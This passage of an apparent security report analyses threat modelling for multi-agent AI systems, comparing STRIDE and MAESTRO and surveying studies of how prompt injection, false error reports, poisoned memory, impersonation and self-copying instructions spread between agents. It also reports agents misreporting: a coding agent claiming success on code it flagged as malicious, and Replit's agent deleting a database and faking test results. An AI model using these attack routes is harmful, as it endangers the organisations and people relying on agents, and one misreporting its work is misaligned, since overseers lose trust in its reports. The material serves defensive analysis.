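Even with an extra letter, the team still examines one element at a time. In the earlier case of the false bank account, which involved no hidden instruction, the team would learn from the spoofing question that an outsider can forge a vendor's email. But it would not learn from the checklist that Checker later relies on the forgery, through Reader's note, as evidence for a payment. To see that, the team has to follow the information from the mailbox through the notes to Payer.

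### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. Ken Huang introduced it on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, reviews STRIDE and five other methods and finds much the same gaps in all of them. They give little guidance on attacks against the models themselves, on the unpredictable behaviour of agents, or on agents that collude or compete. MAESTRO is meant to fill these gaps by dividing the system into layers:

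| Layer | What belongs there | In the invoice system | One of Huang's threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI models | The model behind Reader | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, retrieval and other stored data | Vendor records and vendor notes | Altered data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits from which developers build agents | The software that runs the agents | Malicious code in a library |
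| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | The company's servers | An intruder moves from one server to another |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Payment logs | False monitoring data that hides an attack |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | The approval rule for large payments | An AI security agent overlooks an attack |
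| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents in their dealings with users, applications and other agents | The five agents at work | One agent impersonates another |

The method has six steps. A team assigns the components to layers, searches for threats within each layer, searches for threats across layers, rates the threats by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and then implements them and monitors for new threats. For the search within layers, Huang lists about fifty typical threats, with thirteen in the agent ecosystem and six or seven in each of the other layers.

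Some of the fifty threats are STRIDE's threats in a new setting. Denial of service, for example, appears in four layers. The lists are still useful because STRIDE examines only what somebody has drawn on the map. The map of the invoice system contains no servers or software libraries, so a team that went through all 93 questions would never consider a malicious library. With MAESTRO, the team would have to ask what belongs in layers 3 and 4, and would notice that those parts were missing from the map.

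Attacks that cross layers are the main reason for having layers at all. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure in layer 4 and reaches a running agent. From there the attacker plants false data in the agent's data store, in layer 2. The next update of the model uses that data for training, so the damage reaches layer 1. A specialist in servers might treat the break-in as a problem of access, and a specialist in models might treat the bad training data as a problem of quality, and neither would see one attack. Huang lists five kinds of cross-layer threat:

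- a compromised supplier or component
- an intruder's movement from layer to layer
- the gain of extra privileges
- data that leaks through another layer
- an agent's distorted goal that spreads to other agents

MAESTRO provides little guidance on finding such threats. A team should analyse how weaknesses in one layer could affect the others, but seven layers form 42 ordered pairs, and the method doesn't specify where to begin. The team can write the layer number beside each component on the attack surface map and follow the paths already coloured there. The map then shows that the forged email enters through the agents in layer 7, is stored in the notes in layer 2, and returns to layer 7 when Checker reads it and Payer pays.

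However, an attack can pass from one agent to another without crossing layers. Reader, Orchestrator and Payer all belong to layer 7 when they exchange messages, so the hidden sentence in Reader's signed report can lead to a payment within that layer. The nearest entries in the layer's list are manipulating an agent's goals and misusing its tools, which describe the attack's result but not its route. Huang covers messages in a separate list of common architectures, where the threats to systems with several agents are intercepted messages and false identities. Reader's signature already guards against most of that. Prompt injection appears by name only under conversational agents. A team that follows MAESTRO's layers but skips the list of architectures could therefore miss the threat from Reader's signed message, which is also hard to find with STRIDE.

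*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) proposes a rival scheme that puts more emphasis on this point. It has four layers, Core, Connection, Cognition and Compliance, and classifies interaction failures separately from failures of models, infrastructure and governance.

Sorting components into layers also takes judgement. *AAGATE* (2025), which describes a platform for governing agents, assigns the server that runs its language model to layer 1, although another team might reasonably choose layer 4. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) fits its own system into MAESTRO's seven layers, but the "MAESTRO layers" column in its table of threats includes Memory, Planning and Action, which are not among the seven. Such differences do no harm if the team still finds the threat, but they matter when a company gives each layer to a different department,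 because a component on the border between two layers may end up with no department responsible for it.

Layers may not be the best way to group threats when choosing defences. Aviv and colleagues used layers to search for threats, then regrouped their 48 threats by the part of the payment protocol that fails first, such as the signing authority or the transaction record. The threats within each of these smaller groups share a fix.

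### Three case studies from OWASP

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) uses MAESTRO to apply OWASP's list of agent threats to example systems. *Case Studies*, a summary of the guide's three hypothetical examples, presents them as plausible scenarios based on common designs and known attack patterns.

The first system is an agent that handles employees' expense claims. It looks up company policy in a collection of documents, uses tools to process a claim, and has a human reviewer. The most dangerous finding is a chain across three layers. Suppose an employee claims $180 for dinner with a client, and the company's limit for meals is $75:

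1. In layer 1, the language model invents a rule that the limit does not apply to dinners with clients.
2. In layer 2, the agent searches the policy documents for text similar to this rule. It finds a passage saying that the company reimburses client dinners on presentation of a receipt. The passage says nothing about the limit, but it seems to support the rule.
3. In layer 3, the agent uses its tool to approve the claim.

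The second step is not an independent safeguard, because the question it searches on came from the model's mistake. A similarity search also returns the closest passages it can find, even when none of them answers the question. Ordinary code that compares $180 with $75 would stop the claim regardless of the model's output.

STRIDE has no obvious category for this chain, because nobody impersonates anyone or alters any data, and the agent has permission to approve claims. An analyst looking at each layer alone might also miss it, since models often make mistakes, the search works as designed, and the approval tool carries out the agent's instructions. The case is therefore a fair argument for searching across layers. But despite the guide's title, it involves only one agent, so it isn't evidence that MAESTRO finds failures that arise between agents.

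The other findings about expense claims include a receipt that the agent approves once and flags the next time, old rules that remain in the search index after the policy changes, and an attacker who words a claim so that the search returns a permissive passage. Two more findings, a password left in a code repository and selectively deleted log entries, are familiar from ordinary software.

The second case study concerns ElizaOS, software for agents that trade on blockchains and can hold cryptocurrency. In it, a malicious plugin steals an agent's credentials, a thief takes the keys to an agent's wallet, and an agent stuck in a loop keeps repeating costly transactions. Several agents also react to the same market signals and unintentionally crash the price of a token. Because blockchain transactions are hard to reverse, the summary recommends firm spending limits and automatic cut-offs over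 measures that repair the damage afterwards. The same reasoning applies to Payer if the bank cannot recall a payment.

The third case study covers threats to MCP. An attacker may impersonate a legitimate client or a legitimate server. An operator may expose a server to the open network, and clients that share a server may interfere with each other. An agent may call a tool so often that it exhausts a budget, and a vague description of a tool's inputs may lead the client and the server to interpret the same value differently.

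The summary lists seventeen threats besides the three-layer chain. About half fit easily under one of STRIDE's headings, including the stolen keys, the deleted log entries and the false server. Most of the others have no attacker or depend on how a model behaves. Only the price crash inherently requires several agents, though interference between clients may also involve more than one. The case studies are therefore stronger evidence that STRIDE overlooks model behaviour than that it overlooks interaction between agents.

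### Extend STRIDE, use layers, or choose no method?

Those who extend STRIDE can point out that many engineers already know it and that it starts from a diagram they have to draw anyway. Huang agrees that it is relatively easy to learn and a good place to start. Zambare and colleagues prefer MAESTRO, but they cite two earlier studies in which researchers used STRIDE on language-model applications and identified injection and privilege abuse. Analysts can therefore use STRIDE to find at least some of the threats that its critics say it misses, if they know about those threats.

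The case for a layered method is that agents add parts that the older checklists did not anticipate, and that the worst attacks run through several of those parts. *AAGATE* adopts MAESTRO for this reason, arguing that STRIDE often misses risks that emerge from an agent's behaviour or cross layers. The argument is plausible, and the servers and libraries missing from the invoice map illustrate it. However, Huang compares the older methods only by what their categories contain, and he reports no trial in which teams used them on an agent system and failed.

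Version 1.1 of OWASP's general guide to agent threats, from December 2025, starts from a diagram of a typical agent and explains the threats in terms of its parts, such as the model, tools and memory. It follows no particular threat-modelling method. OWASP explains that methods can create "cognitive barriers" that deter newcomers from understanding new threats, and that MAESTRO also covers threats to ordinary software and machine learning, while the guide is only about agents.

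The first reason is somewhat persuasive. MAESTRO's list for layer 7 mixes threats that matter to the invoice company, such as impersonation, with others that do not, such as false reviews in agent marketplaces, and a newcomer has to tell them apart. But OWASP made this choice for a reference document, and the guide still recommends that teams choose a method that suits their organisation. It also points out what MAESTRO adds. OWASP's multi-agent guide had used MAESTRO eight months earlier.

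The guide also calls MAESTRO an extension of STRIDE, so a team can use both. The invoice company could ask STRIDE's questions about its existing map, add a question about hostile content for each agent, and then go through MAESTRO's layers to see what the map omits. The team would still need to trace the paths from outsiders to payments to find the forged email and the signed report.

### Coverage, precision and recall

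A claim that a method "covers" agent threats can mean that the method mentions them or that teams using it find them in a real design. Coverage is the share of a list of known threats that a method or catalogue mentions. Precision and recall measure how well a team finds threats in a real design. Precision is the share of the team's reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of the real threats that the team reports. Suppose the invoice system has twenty real threats, and a team reports ten, of which eight are real. The team's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%, however many threats its handbook contains.

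*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) provides the older baseline for STRIDE. In the study, 57 master's students in computer science worked in teams to apply STRIDE to the design of an ordinary software system, and the researchers compared the results with a reference analysis. Precision was about 81% and recall about 36%, which means that most of the threats the students reported were correct, but they missed nearly two-thirds of the threats. Experienced engineers might do better, and the study doesn't show how either group would do with agents.

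Low recall is a good reason to have more than one group search the same design. If each group independently found 36% of the threats, two groups would together find 1 − 0.64², or 59%, and three would find 74%. In practice the gain is smaller, because some threats are easier to find and groups tend to find the same ones. Groups that use different methods may overlap less, which would be another reason to combine STRIDE with MAESTRO, but this is a guess that needs testing.

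*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), the largest recent comparison, measures how well 16 security frameworks cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. To build the list of threats, Nguyen and colleagues first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then had a generative AI model propose threats to each part and explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates, and the resulting list has nine categories. Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework against every threat on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2.

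The framework from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage of the 16 frameworks, at 65.3%. On average, the frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (1.231), the tendency of agents to behave differently from run to run, and next lowest on data leakage (1.340). Five threats were not covered by any framework.

According to the paper's abstract, no framework reaches majority coverage of any single category. This conflicts with these figures if coverage means a share of the list. A framework's overall coverage would then be the average of its coverage in the nine categories, weighted by their size, so a framework that covers 65.3% of the whole list must cover at least 65.3% of some category. The claim and the figures can both be correct only if the paper defines coverage in two different ways.

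The list also deserves some caution because an AI model proposed the threats, the paper mentions only one professional in its description of the expert review, and the people who built the list also did the scoring. Some of the threats are unlikely to concern most companies, such as attackers who study the temperature of graphics processors to time an overload. Most importantly, a framework can score well for mentioning a threat even if its users fail to recognise that threat in their own system. For instance, a team may read a long description of poisoned memory and still not realise that the vendor notes are a memory.

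Besides adding the extra category, Bandara and colleagues built ASTRIDE as a program that reads a diagram and predicts threats. Several AI models that can interpret images each make a prediction, and a separate language model combines the results. The training material was about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with their threats, and the researchers set aside about 200 of these for testing. They could have used this test set to measure precision and recall, but the paper doesn't give the share of correct and missed threats. It reports how the models' error fell during training and shows a few examples.

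In one example, a model found one weakness before training and three afterwards. This is encouraging, but a few examples cannot establish the paper's claim of accuracy. The model's error was consistently higher on diagrams it had not trained on than on the training diagrams, sometimes three times as high. Bandara and colleagues see signs of overfitting in this, meaning that the model had partly memorised its examples. The data was also generated, so if the labelling software missed some kind of threat, a model trained on its labels would learn to miss it too, and a test on similar diagrams would not reveal the omission.

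In two studies, researchers used MAESTRO to find threats and then tried them out. Zambare and colleagues built an agent that monitors a computer network, identified ten classes of threat to it, and carried out two attacks on the prototype. They replayed network traffic to overload the agent, and they altered the log file that serves as its memory. Updates slowed down and the computing load rose, so both threats were real. But a team using STRIDE could have found either one, because the first is a denial of service and the second is tampering. The system also has only one agent, so the attacks did not test interactions between agents.

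Aviv and colleagues had no complete public deployment of the payment protocol to examine, so they built a test version and demonstrated attacks covering the eight threats they had rated highest. This is better evidence that a MAESTRO analysis can find serious problems where several agents interact, but it is evidence only about precision, and only for those eight of the 48 threats. Measuring recall would require a separate list of the system's flaws, for example flaws planted without telling the analysts.

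## How do attacks pass from one agent to another?

An attack passes between agents when something that one agent sends, stores or appears to have sent changes what another agent does. The attacker has to reach only the first agent, because the system's ordinary traffic carries the attack to the others. This can happen through at least seven mechanisms, each with its own precondition and its own indicator on an attack surface map.

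| Mechanism | Precondition | Sign on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed instructions | An agent that reads outside text can send prose to another agent | A path of prose arrows from an outsider to an agent with a powerful tool |
| Borrowed authority | A stronger agent acts for a weaker one without checking who is behind the request | An agent that outsiders can write to, with an arrow to one that has more permissions |
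| Poisoned shared memory | An agent stores outside text that another agent later trusts | A store whose writer reads outside text and whose reader makes decisions |
| Altered messages | The attacker can change messages on their way | An unsigned arrow that crosses a network or gateway someone else could control |
| False identities and abused protocols | The receiver accepts a sender's name, position or status report without proof | An arrow whose starting point nobody authenticates |
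| Self-copying instructions | Agents repeat received text in what they send | A loop of prose arrows |
| Confirmed falsehoods | Two checks rely on the same source | Two arrows into a decision that lead back to one origin |

An unlabelled arrow on a map of the system can leave out some of these signs. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a method for drawing possible attacks as graphs, labels each connection between agents as direct output, short-term memory, long-term memory or an indirect flow through a shared resource. A team that uses the same labels on its own map can tell which text disappears when a task ends and which remains for later tasks.

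### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a system that analyses financial documents. It has an orchestrator and five other agents, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controls some of the content the agents read, but none of the agents. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 hostile texts for each of 14 attacks and tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role, despite standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

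The attacks fall into four categories. Direct attacks arrive in the user's input, indirect attacks in the output of tools, and attacks between agents in the messages they exchange. Cascading attacks disrupt the orchestrator's coordination, for instance by making it send a task to the wrong agent. The table gives the success rate in each category, first with standing instructions alone and then with each of four defences added.

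| | Direct (3 attacks) | Indirect (4) | Between agents (4) | Cascading (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters on everything entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Alerts on unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
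| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The most successful single attack, at 48%, hid instructions in documents that the retrieval agent read. Signatures, filters and alerts each helped mainly in one or two columns, which is a reason to combine them. Limiting tools by role stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, but an agent can still misuse a permitted one, so the rates in that row remain high. The four defences together added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages.

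Two of the results are hard to explain. Signatures cut attacks between agents by 91%, which Paul and Nandy attribute to the fact that injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But a deceived agent signs its own message, as Reader did when it sent the report containing the hidden sentence, so no forgery is needed. The record of origin could help if receivers distrusted any message to which outside text had contributed, but they describe no such rule. It is also unclear why the filters, which inspect every message between agents, left the success rate of attacks in those messages unchanged at exactly 31%.

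The totals also need care. Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the last row of their results averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks. They report the highest rate among the three models for each attack, which makes the undefended system look worse than a typical one. But they refined their texts to get past the standing instructions and then kept the set fixed, so an attacker who adapted to the new defences might do better. They cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. Paul and Nandy's study is a workshop paper, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

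### Relayed instructions

The sentence hidden in the invoice is a relayed instruction that passes from Reader through Orchestrator to Payer. Reader can pass it on without obeying it. The relay lets an outsider instruct Payer, which no outsider can contact directly.

Paul and Nandy tried four ways of passing an attack from one agent to another. An instruction embedded in one agent's output succeeded in 36% of attempts, and output formatted to look like a system message succeeded in 34%. Very long output succeeded in 28%, because it pushed the receiving agent's standing instructions out of the text its model could take in at once. Hostile text that made an agent request work from agents outside the intended chain succeeded in 26%. Fixed message fields would block most of these attacks, and a length limit would block the one that relies on very long output.

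In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a system of ten agents in five layers, including a reviewer, a critic and a final validator, and ran it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Hostile text from a retrieved page passed through at least two handoffs unflagged in 61% to 72% of runs, depending on the model. It typically travelled four to six handoffs, and the system recovered the correct answer less than 10% of the time. The three checking agents therefore gave little protection, probably because they read the same contaminated material as the other agents.

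Agents do not always relay what they receive. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group chat in which one agent revealed a secret, but the other two, which had no task that required them to repeat it, did not. An agent whose work consists of summarising or forwarding text is much more likely to pass on an attack. On the invoice map, those agents are Reader and Orchestrator.

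### Borrowed authority

An attacker who reaches a weak agent can use it to persuade a stronger one, which then becomes a confused deputy. The request may be disguised as a status report or an error message, which agents also exchange and which an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. For example, if a tool fails, a good orchestrator tries another way.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited this helpful habit. They placed a false error report in a web page or file, and the remedy it suggested involved running the attacker's code. The agent that read it passed on the report, and the orchestrator told another agent, which had permission to run code, to apply the remedy. The attacker could then control the computer or steal data from it.

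The researchers tested three agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with models from OpenAI and Google, and ran each variant ten times. In the main test, which used a malicious web page, they report average attack success rates of 45% to 64% across five ways of organising the agents. Their figures for individual models imply averages of 49% to 77% instead, apparently because the reported AutoGen averages come from a different test. Known forms of indirect prompt injection almost never worked on the same systems.

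GPT-4o's results show why testing each agent alone is not enough. A system running on GPT-4o never executed the harmful code when a user asked for it directly, but executed it in 58% to 90% of runs with the malicious web page, depending on the framework. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to run. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write the code and another wrote it instead.

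The invoice system has the same weakness. The reports that Payer and Messenger send to Orchestrator carry no authority, but a false bank error that recommends another account could still lead Orchestrator to order a new payment. A team should therefore give error and status messages their own arrows in the system diagram.

### A weakness in ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit each other when one cannot finish a task alone. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how somebody with few permissions could exploit this ability.

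Costello used an account that could open support tickets but not read other people's. He opened one with an instruction in its description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instruction and recruited another agent, which could read and change records. That agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own, where he could read them. In further tests he gained an administrator's role and sent data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

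The attack worked because the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the text. OWASP warns more generally that an agent can inherit excessive permissions from a user's session. Three default settings made the recruitment possible: the available language models supported discovery, ServiceNow put agents deployed in the same place on one team, and it made each newly published agent discoverable.

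ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified the documentation, according to AppOmni and The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025). AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that the company emailed its customers about the risk and left the feature on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on.

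The agents did what their settings allowed, and the product is meant to let specialised agents cooperate. But Costello read the ticket even though the access rules barred him from doing so. If a default setting lets a user get round an access rule, a warning in the documentation protects only the customers who read it and act on it.

AppOmni's finding shows that the route existed in a deployed product, but AppOmni gives no success rate for the attack. The company sells a tool that monitors for such attacks. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the case as risk research rather than as an incident. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one that changes records. It also recommends requiring a person's approval whenever a tool changes records or sends email.

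### Poisoned shared memory

Costello's ticket also worked as a shared memory, since it held the instruction until an administrator's agent read it. A false vendor note can sit unread in the same way, and deleting the original email does not remove it. Checker may read the note again with every later invoice from that vendor, so one email gives the attacker many chances.

OWASP says that agents add two main points of attack, memory and tools, and considers memory especially vulnerable where agents learn from each other's conversations. None of Paul and Nandy's 14 attacks targets memory that outlasts a task, so their rates offer little guidance on attacks that spread through it. Wherever Gandhi and colleagues' label for long-term memory appears on a map, the team can ask whether anyone could find and delete everything that came from a particular email.

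### Altered messages

An attacker who can alter messages in transit does not need to deceive the sender. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that intercepts every message sent to one agent. A separate language model reads the messages and writes instructions to mislead that agent, then judges how well they worked and tries again. The attacker knows the system's task but not its structure or which models it uses.

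He et al. ran GPT-4o agents on AutoGen in four arrangements. The attacker tried either to make the system refuse all work or to plant something specific in its output, such as a wrong answer to a biology question or an unwanted function in a program.

| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Every agent connected | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong biology answer | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
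| Unwanted function in a program | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal to answer biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the one before it, so a false message goes unchallenged. When agents can discuss a question, some of them notice a wrong answer and object. They are less likely to object to an extra function in a program that otherwise works. The arrangements also differed in the number of agents and in how they reached a final answer, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of discussion.

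The team also tried the attack on two existing systems for writing software. MetaGPT, which is organised as a chain, produced the unwanted function in at least 75% of cases, whichever agent's messages the attacker intercepted. In ChatDev, the attack never worked on the two agents that act as chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases on the two that take part in coding. The team attributes the attack's failures to ChatDev's restrictions on what each phase may discuss and produce. This supports using fixed message fields between Reader and Orchestrator.

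The attacker must be able to alter messages between agents. This is difficult if all five invoice agents run on the company's own servers, because the attacker would first have to break in. It is easier when agents belong to different organisations or when a gateway decrypts and forwards their messages. Signing the messages is a well-tested remedy in both cases.

### False identities and abused protocols

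An attacker can also impersonate an agent. Bappy and colleagues point out that many agent frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow, not by a credential. When a call fails and the orchestrator retries it, the orchestrator accepts any program that answers from that position as the right agent. In their ten-agent system, later agents accepted and forwarded material from impostors in 76% to 78% of runs. The reviewing agents filtered out some of the damage, so the final answers suffered less than in the other attacks.

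The researchers chose their attacks by studying 147 records of agents working with no attacker present. In 77 of them, they found conditions that could allow a substitution, such as a repeated call with no check on who answered. All 147 had received a perfect security score under the benchmark's own rules.

Impersonating a person can be as useful to an attacker as impersonating an agent. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) describes a different ServiceNow weakness, which the company did treat as a flaw. It affected Now Assist AI Agents and let someone without a login act as another user, with all of that user's permissions. ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and, in October 2025, fixed most of the systems it hosts. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

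A year later, ServiceNow announced signed credentials for agents. According to Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026), the company claims that other programs can verify the credentials at each step and that permissions narrow each time one agent delegates to another, but the announcement contains no test results. This narrowing could have blocked Costello's attack if the agent that categorised tickets had not been allowed to read other tickets, because it could not have passed that permission on.

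An attacker can abuse a protocol without faking an identity, by getting a genuine agent to send a valid message at the wrong time. Bappy and colleagues made their planning agent report that the work was already complete. In 81% to 86% of runs, the orchestrator accepted the report and skipped the remaining steps, including the checks. In the invoice system, the equivalent is a "match" that reaches Orchestrator before Checker has compared anything. Ordinary code can prevent this by refusing a payment unless it finds a record of the comparison. On the map, this weakness appears as an arrow carrying a claim that work is done, with no second arrow carrying the evidence.

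### Instructions that copy themselves

A hostile text can include an instruction to repeat the whole text in every message. Each agent that obeys then infects the next one, as a computer worm spreads from machine to machine. Lee and Tiwari introduced this attack in *Prompt Infection* (2024) to challenge the belief that dividing work among agents makes a system safer. According to Triedman and colleagues' summary, the attack led systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Lee and Tiwari also tested labelling messages from other agents, and found that neither this nor any older defence was enough on its own.

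If each agent infected by such a text writes to *k* others, and each of those becomes infected with probability *q*, one infection causes *kq* new ones on average. The outbreak dies out if *kq* is below one. If email assistants each write to ten colleagues' assistants, an outbreak can sustain itself once *q* exceeds 10%, so a defence that stops 80% of copies would not be enough. In a system of five agents the threshold hardly matters, because a few successful copies can reach everyone.

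Later studies add detail but don't settle how large the danger is. Triedman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cohen and others in which a self-copying text spread through a simulated company's email assistants and extracted confidential data. Its success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old messages. Bappy and colleagues showed that hostile text can cross four to six handoffs in a system with newer models, but they didn't measure whether it multiplied. The group chat in which two agents kept a leaked secret to themselves suggests that some systems resist such spread.

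The invoice map contains a loop that is easy to overlook because part of it lies outside the company. Messenger emails vendors, a vendor's agents may read the email and reply, and Reader reads the reply. Self-copying text could spread through this loop between companies that have never agreed to connect their agents.

### False information that later agents confirm

The forged email about a vendor's new bank account succeeded because the note that Checker relied on came from the same attacker as the invoice. Two independent checks that each miss one forgery in ten will together miss only one in a hundred, but if the second check relies on the first one's source, together they may still miss one in ten.

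Bappy and colleagues tested a more aggressive version that used poisoned plans and false verdicts attributed to the reviewer and the critic. The orchestrator accepted the false result without verifying it in 79% to 83% of runs. Bappy and colleagues note that language models tend to express wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so the wording of a report does little to help an orchestrator tell which answers are right.

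Adding more agents helps only if they have information that the attacker did not supply. In the biology questions, agents could recognise a wrong answer during discussion because GPT-4o has some knowledge of biology. But no model has knowledge of a vendor's bank account, so five more checkers reading the same note would all agree with it. The company needs a source the attacker cannot reach, such as a phone call to a number already in the vendor records. Even without an attacker, a model's own mistake can gain support in the same way.

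### Why success rates do not carry over

The invoice company can't look up the chance that a relayed instruction will reach Payer, because the rates change a great deal even within a single study when the researchers alter one thing.

| What changed | Setting | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Triedman and colleagues' web attack on MetaGPT | 2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 90% (GPT-4o) |
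| Where the hostile text was | Triedman and colleagues' attacks on one AutoGen system with GPT-4o | 25% (an image on a web page) | 97% (a local file) |
| The victim's place in the discussion | He and colleagues' wrong biology answer | 43.9% (second of three agents) | 95.3% (third) |
| How persuasive the attacker was | He and colleagues' wrong biology answer | 13.6% | 43.9% |

Newer models still differ in how often attacks against them succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public contest in which attackers got Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to carry out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 16%. Even the more robust models remained vulnerable to persistent attackers.

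Bappy and colleagues tested three models in systems with the same structure and got similar results. They conclude that structure matters more than the model, but their experiment could not measure the effect of structure because they did not vary it. A study by He and colleagues varied the structure and found that it mattered greatly for wrong answers and much less for refusals.

The attacker's effort is the hardest condition to reproduce. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* reports that one prompt, tried once per trial, failed in all five trials against agents connected by A2A. When the attacker could repeat the same prompt up to fifteen times, it worked in three trials out of five. Both results are consistent with a success rate of about 6% per attempt, at which five single attempts would all fail 74% of the time. The attempts may not have been independent, but the five failures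 were weak evidence of safety.

An attacker who revises a failed attack does better than one who repeats it. *IterInject* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the hostile text after each attempt. It succeeded in 86 of 248 cases against the most resistant of four models and in 237 against the least resistant. Of the 635 total successes, 616 went beyond what the starting text achieved on its own. The tests used single agents, but a multi-agent system that reports errors in detail gives an attacker the same kind of feedback.

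The studies also define a successful attack differently. Paul and Nandy count any action outside an agent's role, Triedman and colleagues count only harmful code that runs, and Bappy and colleagues use a separate definition for each attack. These separate definitions may explain why Bappy and colleagues call injection through retrieved pages their most effective attack although its success rate is the lowest of the four. To estimate its own risk, the invoice company would have to test its own agents with their current models, instructions and connections. It would also have to let the testers revise their invoices after each failure, and count only payments to the wrong account as successful attacks.

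## How do you build an attack scenario from known patterns?

An attack scenario is a specific account of who attacks, where they enter, which path they follow, what must be true at each step and what the company loses. A pattern is a more general description of a kind of attack that someone has seen or tried before, such as planting false information in an agent's memory. To turn a pattern into a scenario, a team finds the places on its attack surface map where the pattern's conditions hold, then fills in the details. The seven ways attacks pass between agents are patterns, and published catalogues contain many more.

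### Where the patterns come from

OWASP's general catalogue of agent threats, in its December 2025 version, numbers them from T1 to T17. Each entry has a description, some defences and a few short example attacks. Six questions select the entries that matter for a given system:

| Question | Threats to consider | Where it applies in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, T8 Repudiation and Untraceability | All five agents |
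| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory Poisoning, T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Checker, which reads the vendor notes |
| Does it act through tools or outside services? | T2 Tool Misuse, T3 Privilege Compromise, T4 Resource Overload, T11 Unexpected RCE (remote code execution) and Code Attacks, T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, T17 Supply Chain Compromise | Mainly Payer and Messenger |
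| Does the system rely on authentication? | T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation | Payer's bank credential |
| Does it need people? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop, T15 Human Manipulation | The human approver |
| Do several agents interact? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning, T13 Rogue Agents, T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | The whole system |

For the invoice system as a whole, the answer to every question is yes, so the questions rule nothing out. They are more useful when the team asks them about each agent. For example, only Checker reads notes from earlier tasks, so the team can start looking for poisoned memory there.

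Most of OWASP's examples are hypothetical. In one, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free. Two examples under supply chain attacks are real. In the first, an attacker put a destructive instruction into the code repository of Amazon's Q coding agent, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update, although the instruction failed to run as intended. In the second, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. No supplier was compromised in the Replit case, and OWASP itself blames poor separation between test and production systems, so a team should not rely too heavily on OWASP's headings.

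OWASP's multi-agent guide, from eight months earlier, had already used the numbers T16 and T17 for other threats, both to its expense-claims agent. In that guide, T16 is an unstable model that treats the same receipt differently each time, and T17 is semantic drift, which leaves old rules in the search index. Anyone who cites either number should name the document and its version, or a colleague may investigate the suppliers when the fault is in the search index.

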